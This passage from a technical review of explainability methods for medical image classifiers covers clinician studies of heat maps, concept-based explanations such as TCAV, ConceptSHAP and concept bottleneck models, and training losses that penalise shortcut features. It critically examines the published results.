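An imperfect map could still be useful if it looked worse when the model was wrong. Suppose doctors rate the maps for correct predictions at 7 out of 10 on average and those for wrong predictions at 2. A low rating is then a good reason to distrust the model. If both averages are 6, a low rating gives no such reason, however well the maps match the tumour overall. Poudel and Veksler's lung scans seemed to show the first pattern, but the network made only about a dozen errors. Most of the overlap studies can't be used to test this, because the brain-scan, lymph-node and melanoma studies all left out the cases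 that the network got wrong.

According to the mammogram study by Rafferty and colleagues, Knapič and colleagues (2021) tested LIME and SHAP directly by comparing people's decisions with and without the explanations. The explanations made no statistically significant difference to how long people took to classify an image or how many mistakes they made.

A much larger randomised study tested Grad-CAM instead. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw predictions from an ordinary model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. The biased model might, for example, favour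 pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw heat maps with the predictions.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no map | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with map | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model with map | −9.1 percentage points |

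With the ordinary model, maps added about 1.5 points to the benefit of the predictions alone. With the biased model, they recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians had lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. The biased model's maps highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive reader had a visible reason to reject the prediction. Durak and colleagues therefore seem too optimistic in hoping that an implausible map will prompt someone to check, at least when clinicians have no training with such maps.

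The husky-and-wolf students were much better at noticing a problem than the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. But the students had studied machine learning, the cue was simply snow, and the researchers asked them directly whether they trusted the classifier. The clinicians were diagnosing one patient at a time from written cases, and had to work out for themselves that a highlighted bone or patch of soft tissue meant the model was unreliable. LIME and SHAP maps could have a different effect from Grad-CAM maps. Measuring it would require the same study design, with wrong predictions included and some clinicians seeing no map.

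## Scoring concepts instead of regions

LIME and SHAP can score things other than image regions. They need a list of parts and a way to find the model's output when some parts are missing. A part could be a finding such as an atypical pigment network, if it can be removed. Researchers have tried outlining whole objects or lesions, searching for concepts inside a trained network, and building networks that predict named concepts before the diagnosis. The earlier colour and texture classifiers, which respond to different properties of a mole but have identical region maps, are a useful test of each approach.

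### Outlining objects and lesions

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, use Segment Anything to divide a photograph into objects and their parts, which they call concepts, and compute a Shapley value for each. To save time, they train a surrogate for each photograph:

$$f'(z) = f_{\text{last}}(h(z)).$$

Here $z$ is a mask over the segments, $h$ is a small network that learns to imitate the classifier's internal features, and $f_{\text{last}}$ is the classifier's final layer, copied unchanged. With this copied layer, the surrogate's explanations scored 81.8 out of 100 on the insertion test on ImageNet photographs, compared with 50.4 when the final layer was trained from scratch and 78.1 for a linear surrogate. But copying the layer requires access to the network's weights, so this version isn't model-agnostic, although the paper describes it as model-agnostic.

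In the main comparison on ImageNet, the method scored 83.4 on insertion. LIME with ordinary superpixels came second with 76.6. (The paper's text names DeepLIFT as second, but its table gives DeepLIFT 75.2.) On the deletion test, where lower is better, the method had a smaller lead, scoring 23.8 against 25.3 for both LIME and DeepLIFT. Six graduate students also chose the most understandable explanation for 200 photographs, with three students judging each photograph. At least two of the three agreed on 184 photographs, and they chose this method for 137 of those.

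Sun and colleagues warn that the method depends on how well Segment Anything works on a given type of image. In *LCE*, Kong and colleagues found that its segments of breast ultrasound scans often covered nearly the whole scan or almost none of it. They instead use a version trained on medical images and guide it with points from Grad-CAM and boxes around LIME's superpixels. When two of the resulting outlines overlap by more than 90%, the software discards the smaller. Few segments remain, so the software can calculate Shapley values directly from the classifier, without a surrogate.

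A segment that covers the whole scan does very well on an insertion test, because revealing it restores the original image. Kong and colleagues therefore multiply the usual scores by the share of the image that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{Effect Score} = \left(1-\frac{P_s}{P_o}\right)\frac{\text{insertion} + (1-\text{deletion})}{2},$$

where $P_s$ is the average number of pixels shown during the test and $P_o$ is the number in the whole image.

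| Method, on a public breast ultrasound collection | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Effect Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCE | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Explain Any Concept | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

LCE scores highest only on the new measure, which corrects for how much of the image an explanation shows. The correction addresses a real problem, since the scores imply that Explain Any Concept showed roughly 73% of the image on average and LCE roughly 13%. But it also penalises a faithful explanation when the network uses a large area.

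Five sonographers ranked LCE against six other methods. They ranked LCE first most often on both collections of scans, but only about 20% of the time, compared with the 14% expected from random rankings.

Outlining a lesion as one segment stops the ranking from depending on how finely the software divides the lesion. But these methods still score regions. Hiding the segment removes the lesion's colour, texture and margin together, so the colour and texture classifiers would again get identical maps.

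Naming the segments still doesn't show which of their properties mattered to the prediction. *SAM 3* (2025) presents a model from Meta that outlines every object matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". If a similar model could reliably outline a "nodule", the map would have a medical term on it, but the term would only identify the place.

### Concept directions in a trained network

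*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that can distinguish properties that share a place in the image. It uses the network's internal activations, the numbers that a layer produces for an image. A user collects a set of images that show a concept, such as coarse texture, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images.

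TCAV then measures how the score for class $k$ changes when the activations of an image $x$ move slightly in that direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h_k(a(x)+\epsilon v_C)-h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

Here $a(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. For example, a layer with two activations might have the gradient $(0.6, -0.2)$. If the concept vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the sensitivity is $0.48 - 0.12 = 0.36$. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which the sensitivity is positive. If it is positive for 90 of 100 melanoma images, the score is 0.90.

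This can distinguish the colour classifier from the texture classifier if both are neural networks. The user can define coarse texture with images of pale, rough surfaces, so that the vector doesn't also point towards dark colours. Moving along the vector should then raise the texture classifier's score but not change the colour classifier's.

Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. A vector can pass this test and still represent something other than the named concept. One trained on photographs of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, apparently because executives wear pinstriped suits. A vector for an atypical pigment network could likewise pick up the dark colour of the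 melanomas in the example images. Replacing the random images with images of typical networks, as Kim and colleagues suggest for related concepts, would help if the typical and atypical sets are otherwise similar.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on four networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned photographs, with a different proportion of wrong captions for each network. It measured each network's accuracy without captions to find out whether the network relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty online participants who looked at heat maps from two gradient-based methods correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards TCAV, because the study did not test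 how well people interpret TCAV scores.

The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one that they don't. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to aneurysms that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight.

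TCAV scores count only the sign of each sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.36. Each sensitivity measures the effect of only a small change toward the concept, so a network whose output has levelled off may appear insensitive to a concept it relies on.

### Dividing a completeness score

A list of concepts with high TCAV scores may explain little of what a network does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how much of the network's accuracy survives when only the concepts are available. They keep each image part's similarity to the concept vectors and discard the other activations. A small network $g$ then learns to rebuild usable activations from these similarities, and the original network's later layers make the prediction. The completeness of a set of concepts $S$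 is

$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy using only } S - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}.$$

If the full network is 90% accurate, guessing is 50% accurate and the concepts alone allow 86%, completeness is 0.90.

ConceptSHAP divides this number among the concepts using the Shapley formula, with $\eta$ as the value function. Suppose one concept has a completeness of 0.50 alone, another has 0.30, and together they reach 0.90. The first contributes 0.50 alone and 0.60 when added to the second, so it gets the average, 0.55. The second gets 0.35 by the same calculation. These scores describe the network's accuracy on a whole dataset, whereas a SHAP map describes one prediction. Yeh and colleagues also calculate a version for each class.

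The method searches for concept vectors that are complete, different from one another and close to groups of similar image parts, and people then name the concepts by looking at those parts. In a test on artificial images whose labels depended on five of 15 shapes, participants recognised all five in the concepts that the method found, but only three in those from ACE, which groups similar image patches. On animal photographs, one of the concepts was grass, which is easy to name and mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, but is a shortcut.

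Yeh and colleagues checked the scores by adding phrases typical of a concept to film reviews. The average prediction, 0.52 on a scale where higher is more positive, fell to 0.10 with phrases from the most directly negative concept and to 0.36 with phrases from a milder one. The milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. They suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the other concept misses. So a concept's ConceptSHAP score doesn't predict how much adding the concept to an input changes the prediction. The published scores of the four concepts add up to 0.90, but they should add up to the completeness, which the paper gives as 0.97.

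Completeness measures how well $g$ can recover the network's predictions from a concept, but the network may not use that concept. Suppose every dark mole in the data is also coarse, and the colour classifier's layer encodes both properties. Either concept alone can recover all the predictions, so each gets a ConceptSHAP score of 0.50, although the classifier doesn't use texture. The conditional version of SHAP had the same problem with the mole and the ruler. TCAV can avoid it because its example images don't have to come from the same data.

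TCAV and ConceptSHAP both need access to the network's internals, so neither is model-agnostic. Some newer methods of this kind also report where a concept appears. *CE-FAM* (2025) identifies a region and a contribution for each concept. *CFM* (2026) explains segmentation by ranking the concepts at each pixel. It scores each concept by multiplying how active it is at that pixel by the similarity between the concept's vector and the text of the predicted label.

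### Building the concepts into the model

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then derives the diagnosis from them alone:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

Suppose a model for skin lesions scores two concepts from 0 to 1, an atypical network $c_1$ and asymmetry $c_2$, and calculates its score for "malignant" as

$$\hat y = 0.05 + 0.50\,c_1 + 0.30\,c_2.$$

For one photograph, the concept scores are 0.9 and 0.8, so the model returns 0.74. The concepts now take the place of regions in SHAP, and their averages over all photographs replace the hidden ones. If those averages are 0.3 and 0.5, the average output is 0.35 and the attributions are

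$$\phi_1 = 0.50\,(0.9-0.3) = 0.30, \qquad \phi_2 = 0.30\,(0.8-0.5) = 0.09.$$

The concept scores add up to the difference between 0.74 and 0.35. LIME with the same replacements gives the same scores, apart from the small effect of its penalty. Asymmetry, which has no region of its own, now has a score.

A dermatologist who sees that the pigment network is typical can set $c_1$ to 0, which lowers the output from 0.74 to 0.29. This drop of 0.45 is larger than the SHAP attribution of 0.30 because SHAP measures the concept's effect relative to its average score, while the correction sets the score to zero.

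When the last step, from concepts to prediction, is linear, anyone can read the weights, so LIME and SHAP add little. They are more useful when that step is nonlinear. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that grades osteoarthritis in knee X-rays by passing ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, through a small neural network. With only ten concepts, a computer can calculate the Shapley values exactly.

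Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training such models. An independent bottleneck learns the diagnosis from the experts' concept labels, while a sequential one learns it from the concept scores of an already trained first part. A joint bottleneck trains both parts together by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the concept scores follow the experts' labels more closely. The experiments tested all three on the knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake on the grading scale.

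| Model | Error in knee grade | Wrong bird species | Error in knee concepts | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee data, but it raised the error on the bird data by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Linear classifiers trained on the ordinary network's activations predicted the concepts with much higher error than the bottlenecks did. This matters for TCAV because a network that wasn't trained on a concept may have no direction in its activations that matches the concept well.

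### When a concept score contains something else

An attribution over the concept layer explains only the step from concepts to diagnosis. The first part of the model is still a neural network that reads pixels, and its score for "atypical network" may contain information beyond that concept. Researchers call this leakage.

Suppose the model above gives an atypical network a score of 0.7 when the skin is clean and 0.9 when there is ink beside the mole. Both count as "present", so the concept is 100% accurate by the usual measure. But the ink raises the final score by $0.50 \times 0.2 = 0.10$, and SHAP attributes that 0.10 to the atypical network. A dermatologist would find this explanation harder to question than a heat map that was bright on the ink.

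Joint training makes leakage more likely, because the model can improve its diagnosis by adjusting the concept scores. In the bird experiment, $\lambda$ was 0.01, so the training loss gave an error in one attribute a hundredth of the weight of the same error in the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which re-examines these models on the same data, uses the same $\lambda$ and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this choice. The joint model's lower species error is consistent with leakage, but its attribute scores were also slightly more accurate, so it may simply have learned better features.

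The bird labels provide clearer evidence that a concept score may not measure the concept it is named after. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even in a photograph that hid its wings. A model could therefore do well by recognising a crow from its beak and reporting the attributes of crows. The knee labels don't have this problem, because radiologists assessed each X-ray separately.

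One remedy is to round each concept score to 0 or 1 before the final step. In the ink example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1 and the extra 0.10 disappears. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, and ink could still switch a concept to "present" by raising its score from 0.4 to 0.6. A more direct check is to paint skin over the ink and see whether the concept score changes. LIME or SHAP can help choose what to edit by mapping the regions that affect a concept score instead of the diagnosis.

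### Labelling costs and missing concepts

Concept bottlenecks also need many labels. Ten concepts on 36,369 knee X-rays require about 364,000 labels, and 112 attributes on 11,788 bird photographs require 1.3 million. Koh and colleagues found that the bottlenecks needed far fewer training images to match an ordinary network, particularly on the knee X-rays, which offsets part of the extra labeling. Researchers can also use software to extract labels from existing reports, as Rafferty and colleagues did for XpertXAI.

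A fixed list of concepts is bound to be incomplete. If melanomas in a dataset often show a sign that isn't on the list, the model must either ignore it or encode it in another concept's score. *Explain via Any Concept* notes that users may also want to ask about a new concept after a model is in use. It proposes letting users add concepts by describing them in words, using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses CLIP to score concepts in each segment that Segment Anything outlines, and trains a classifier with those scores as targets. Its explanations both name concepts and show where they appear. These methods avoid the work of labelling concepts, but they depend on CLIP, which may recognise "striped wing" much more reliably than "atypical pigment network".

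Another option is to give the model a separate channel for information that the named concepts don't cover. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this in a language model with over 33,000 concepts, labelled by software. The model's output is an exact sum of contributions, so users can see how much came from named concepts and how much from the rest. They report that the model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and that larger models relied more on the concepts. These results concern text and come from the company that built the model. In an image classifier, a large unnamed contribution would at least show users that the list of concepts was incomplete, though that contribution could also include the ink.

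There is clearer evidence that doctors want concepts than that concepts help them. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 86% of senior radiologists and 70% of trainees said that basing predictions on relevant imaging features makes a model explainable. But the medical tests of these methods have been small. One doctor assessed the TCAV results, one radiologist rated XpertXAI and five sonographers ranked LCE's explanations. None of these studies measured whether the concepts improved clinicians' diagnoses.

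For now, the choice depends mostly on what access someone has to the model. A hospital that can only query a commercial classifier can outline lesions and score each one whole, which removes much of the arbitrariness of superpixels but doesn't identify which property of the lesion mattered. If the hospital has the model's weights and good example images, it can use TCAV to test for a particular property, including one such as asymmetry that has no region. A concept bottleneck makes the diagnosis depend on named scores that a doctor can read and change. However, those scores explain only the bottleneck model's own diagnoses, so training one doesn't reveal what the hospital's existing classifier was using.

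## Ways to use explanations during training

A concept bottleneck builds expert knowledge into a model's design. Explanation-guided training usually keeps an ordinary design and uses explanations or rationales to change the loss, the training data or the choice of model. A rationale is evidence that a person has marked for the model to use, often by outlining an object or lesion. For a classifier that relies on ink beside a mole, the rationale would be the outline of the mole.

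### Adding a penalty to the loss

The most direct approach penalises the classifier when its explanation disagrees with the rationale. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write the general loss as

$$L = L_{\text{pred}}\bigl(f(x), y\bigr) + \lambda\, L_{\text{exp}}\bigl(\mathcal{E}(f,x), R\bigr).$$

Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual prediction error, $\mathcal{E}(f,x)$ is the explanation, $R$ is the rationale and $\lambda$ controls how much disagreement counts.

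Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared attributions outside the mole, and $\lambda$ is 2. One version of the classifier gives a melanoma a score of 0.83, with attributions of 0.40 for the ink and 0.05 for the skin. Its prediction error is $-\ln 0.83 = 0.19$ and its penalty is $2(0.40^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.33$, so the loss is about 0.51. Another version gives the same melanoma a score of 0.80, with attributions of 0.05 for both the ink and the skin. Its loss is $0.22 + 0.01 = 0.23$, so training favours it even though it gives the correct class a slightly lower score.

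A stricter penalty compares the whole map with the rationale, penalizing low attributions inside the mole as well as high ones outside it. This makes sense only if the model should use the whole mole. The rationale can also be something other than an outline. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a study of cracked materials in which the target map came from the physical stress around the tip of the crack.

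### The input-gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the first well-known loss of this kind. Their explanation is the input gradient, meaning the gradient with respect to each pixel. An expert marks the pixels that should not matter, with $A_{nd} = 1$ if pixel $d$ is irrelevant in image $n$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

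The first term is the prediction error, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The second term penalises sensitivity to the marked pixels, and the third penalises large weights $\theta_i$. The loss does not require large gradients on relevant pixels, because those gradients can legitimately be small when an image is far from the decision boundary.

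Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice. The case of two classes suggests why. If the network gives one class a probability $p$ and $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = (1-2p)\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}.$$

At $p = 0.99$, the factor is 0.0099 for the probability itself and −0.98 for the sum of logs. A penalty on the probability's gradient would therefore almost vanish whenever the network was confident, as it often is when it has learned a shortcut. The factor for the sum of logs is zero at $p = 0.5$, so a penalty on its gradient would vanish when the network was most uncertain.

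The main image experiment used Decoy MNIST, a version of a standard handwritten digit dataset. Each image has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and applied the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

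Because the test squares were random, the higher accuracy shows that the network relied on them less. But the conditions were favourable, because the researchers knew the shortcut in advance and could mark it exactly, and it never overlapped the digit. Choosing $\lambda_1$ is also difficult, since images held back from the training set contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores well on them. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction error and the penalty are about equal.

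*Right for Better Reasons* constrains influence functions instead of input gradients, which it criticises for only approximating the decision boundary. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were given slightly more weight.

### Differentiating LIME and SHAP

LIME can also supply the explanation in the loss. Its default version fits a ridge regression, which has an exact solution. Let each row of the matrix $Z$ be a mask, $\Pi$ a diagonal matrix of the copies' weights, $r$ the ridge penalty, and $y_i = f_\theta(x_i)$ the output for copy $i$ from a network with weights $\theta$. Then

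$$\hat\beta = (Z^\top \Pi Z + rI)^{-1} Z^\top \Pi\, y = Wy,$$

$$\frac{\partial \hat\beta_j}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i W_{ji}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta}.$$

The matrix $W$ depends on the masks but not on the network. For a given set of masks, each coefficient is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the network's outputs, and training can differentiate it like any other output. Garreau and Mardaoui prove the corresponding linearity for LIME's limit as the number of masks grows. In the 2016 version of LIME, the coefficients are not linear in the outputs, because it first selects a few regions with the lasso, and that selection can change abruptly as the outputs change. Shapley values are also fixed weighted sums of outputs, and so are KernelSHAP's estimates for a given set of masks.

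The earlier photograph of a lesion and a ruler shows what such a penalty does. With all four masks, equal weights and no ridge penalty, the ruler's coefficient is

$$\beta_{\text{ruler}} = \tfrac12\bigl(0.20 - 0.10\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(0.90-0.40\bigr) = 0.30.$$

Training shrinks the ruler's LIME coefficient by lowering the model's outputs for the two copies of the image that show the ruler and raising them for the two that hide it. Penalising a LIME coefficient is therefore a way of training on altered images.

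However, the network can still use the ruler when the ruler's coefficient is zero. Suppose training changes the scores to 0.40 with both regions hidden, 0.10 with only the ruler visible, 0.60 with only the lesion visible and 0.90 with both visible. The ruler now lowers the score by 0.30 when the lesion is hidden and raises it by 0.30 when the lesion is visible. These effects cancel, so LIME and SHAP both give the ruler a coefficient of zero and the penalty disappears. Yet covering the ruler in the intact photograph would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.60.

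### Cost and noise

The main obstacle is cost. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, LIME uses 1,000 masks for each, and training makes 10 passes through the data (called epochs). The explanations require

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 10 = 100 \text{ million}$$

extra model evaluations, while ordinary training presents an image to the network only 100,000 times. At 1,000 images per second, the extra evaluations would take about 28 hours and the ordinary ones less than two minutes, before counting the time needed to compute gradients. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds for a LIME explanation of a Decoy MNIST image and 0.000045 seconds for an input gradient.

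Explaining a tenth of the images with 100 masks each would cut the extra evaluations to one million, only ten times the ordinary number. But using fewer masks adds sampling noise. In the earlier example with a typical surrogate error of 0.2, a coefficient's standard error would rise from about 0.013 to at least 0.04. Squaring the coefficients turns this noise into a bias, because a region whose true coefficient is zero still receives an average penalty of about $0.04^2 = 0.0016$. The noise is larger when the linear surrogate fits badly, so the penalty also discourages the network from combining evidence across regions. Estimating each coefficient twice with independent masks and multiplying the estimates would remove the bias, but the penalty would still be noisy.

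Training that differentiates LIME or SHAP is also no longer model-agnostic, because it requires the gradient of each output with respect to the network's weights. Anyone who can retrain a neural network already has its weights, but this requirement rules out models such as random forests, which have no such gradients.

A penalty also cannot correct a shortcut that the explanation misses. Ross and colleagues trained a network on an artificial dataset that combined measurements of flowers and tumours. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data, so it had relied on them. But LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. The researchers suggest this may be an unusually bad case for LIME because the features are continuous numbers, not parts it can show or hide.

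### Learned explainers

A learned explainer avoids running hundreds of masks for every new explanation. In FastSHAP, introduced by Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, a separate network takes an image and returns estimated Shapley values in one pass. Training it takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier so that it reproduces the original's predictions from partly hidden images. Its outputs supply the value function $v(S)$.
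2. Pick an image, a class and a random mask, and let the explainer estimate the attributions $\phi_j$.
3. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared error

$$\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2,$$

then repeat with other images and masks.

This is KernelSHAP's regression, but it trains one network to predict the attributions for all images instead of solving a new regression for each. The best solution is the exact Shapley values, given enough data, a flexible enough network and attributions that add up to the right total.

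Once trained, FastSHAP explains images much faster than KernelSHAP. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, KernelSHAP took 454 minutes to explain 1,000 images, while FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes after 694 minutes of training. Including training, FastSHAP therefore saves time after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10, and after about 135 on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) adapts the idea to vision transformers that use 196 patches. Its method, ViT Shapley, hides a patch by making the network's attention layers ignore it, so the patch doesn't have to be replaced with a grey square or generated content. The network still has to be trained on images with missing patches. Without that training, its predictions became much less reliable as more patches were hidden, though most ways of hiding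 patches worked well when less than a quarter were missing.

On X-rays of bones and joints, ViT Shapley scored 0.307 on the deletion test (lower is better), while the best of ten other methods scored 0.537. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 model evaluations per image to match ViT Shapley's accuracy, so the earlier estimate of 1,000 masks is too low for Shapley values over so many patches.

Both papers explain classifiers that have finished training. Using a learned explainer in the training loss is harder, because it goes out of date as the classifier's weights change. At the speed measured on the larger photographs, training a new explainer after each of 10 epochs would take about 24 hours.

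A more basic problem is that the explainer's output is computed from the image and the explainer's own weights, not the classifier's. A penalty on that output would therefore change only the explainer, producing a more plausible map of the same classifier. To avoid this, the two networks could share layers, or the prediction could be computed from the attributions.

### Recent losses that use SHAP

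*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) uses the second approach with ViaSHAP, a model that makes its predictions through estimated Shapley values. Its loss is the prediction error plus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the estimates are from satisfying the Shapley regression. Training generally converged more slowly with a larger $\beta$. This loss encourages accurate attributions, but it doesn't encourage the model to use the evidence an expert prefers.

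Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, adds two SHAP penalties to LightGBM, a program that builds a sequence of decision trees for tabular data. One penalty is the entropy of the attributions,

$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j, \qquad \hat p_j = \frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|},$$

which is low when a few features receive most of the credit. The other penalises differences between the attributions of different examples.

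Neither penalty uses a rationale. A model that relied only on ink would have an entropy of zero, the best possible value, while one that relied equally on a mole's colour and border would have 0.69. The penalty on differences is meant to make explanations agree for similar examples, but the published formula compares every pair, however dissimilar, so it also penalises a model for using different evidence for different cases.

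The reported gains are small. Across five classification datasets, the average F1 score rose from 0.914 to 0.921 and the entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65. Stability, which the method was supposed to improve, fell from 0.865 to 0.860. On five regression datasets, the average error fell from 11.78 to 11.45, but this average combines errors for quantities as different as house prices and sound levels. LightGBM needs derivatives of the loss to build each tree, and Saadallah doesn't explain how it obtains them for the SHAP penalties. The results are better read as a first trial than as evidence that a SHAP loss makes models use the right features.

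Saadallah cites two related methods. SHAPNN uses Shapley values as a regulariser in neural networks for tabular data, and X-SHIELD masks selected features during training according to the explanations.

### Turning a user's corrections into data

Explanations can also guide training without appearing in the loss. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose CAIPI, a method that lets a user correct a model's LIME explanations (the name comes from the caipirinha, a cocktail made with lime). It repeats five steps:

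1. The program selects an unlabelled image, typically one that the classifier is unsure about.
2. It shows the user the image, the predicted label and a LIME explanation.
3. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes irrelevant evidence, the user marks that evidence.
4. For each marked part, the program makes one or more copies of the image in which only that part is different, and gives them the same label.
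5. The program retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

For example, if a dermatologist marks the ink beside a correctly classified melanoma, the program could make copies of the image with random content in that area and label them "malignant". CAIPI needs no gradients from the classifier and works with any explanation method. But when the classifier gets the label wrong, the dermatologist corrects only the label and not the explanation, so a mistake caused by ink adds no such copies to the training data.

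Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on photographs of clothing with corner patches like those in Decoy MNIST. Without the copies, a neural network reached 48% accuracy on the test images. Adding one copy of each training image, with its patch randomised, raised this to 82%. With more copies, accuracy passed the 85% achieved with Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty.

The number of copies matters because the original images remain in the data. With one copy of each, the patch still reveals the label in half of the training images, but with five copies this falls to a sixth.

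In this test, the program randomised the known patches directly, without LIME or a user, so it did not test the full loop. The result shows that altered copies can weaken a shortcut once someone has located it, but it does not show that a user would find the shortcut in a LIME map. In other tests, a simulated user identified every piece of irrelevant evidence that LIME highlighted. On small coloured images that two rules could classify equally well, these corrections steered one type of linear classifier towards the chosen rule but had little effect on another type that tended to use both.

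In a separate study of trust, seventeen students watched a fictional system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images, then said whether they thought it had learned the correct rule. Without explanations, 35% thought so. This rose to 65% when the explanations eventually highlighted the correct pixels and fell to 12% when they never did, even though the predictions were the same in every case. The students noticed wrong evidence, but their task was much easier than that of a doctor looking at a map of a mole, because they already knew the correct rule and it involved only two pixels.

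### Keeping or removing the marked evidence

If experts have already outlined the relevant evidence, training can use the outlines without computing any explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues test two training objectives that do this, both from an earlier method called VisFIS. The sufficiency objective trains the model to give the usual label when only the outlined evidence is visible. The uncertainty objective discourages confident predictions when that evidence is missing.

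For an image of a melanoma with ink beside it, the sufficiency copy would show only the mole and keep the label "malignant". The uncertainty copy would show the skin and ink without the mole, and training would penalise the model for a confident answer. Training on both copies teaches the model that it can make a diagnosis from the mole but not from the ink.

An outline can leave out evidence needed for the diagnosis. If the outline covers only the heart on a chest X-ray, the sufficiency copy hides the edges of the chest, and the model can no longer compare the heart's width with the chest's, as the cardiothoracic ratio requires. Outlining the whole chest would fix this, but would also keep any shortcut inside it. The choice of replacement matters here too, because painting a mole black leaves its silhouette. An uncertainty copy made that way would train the model to be unsure about a shape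 that may help with the diagnosis.

### Choosing among trained models

A developer can also train several models of any type in the ordinary way and choose one by its explanations. The ten ECG networks that Arends and colleagues trained for each diagnosis, for example, had similar accuracy but often different maps. However, an expert who picks the network with the most sensible maps is choosing for plausibility, and if every network relies on the same shortcut, there may be no good one to choose.

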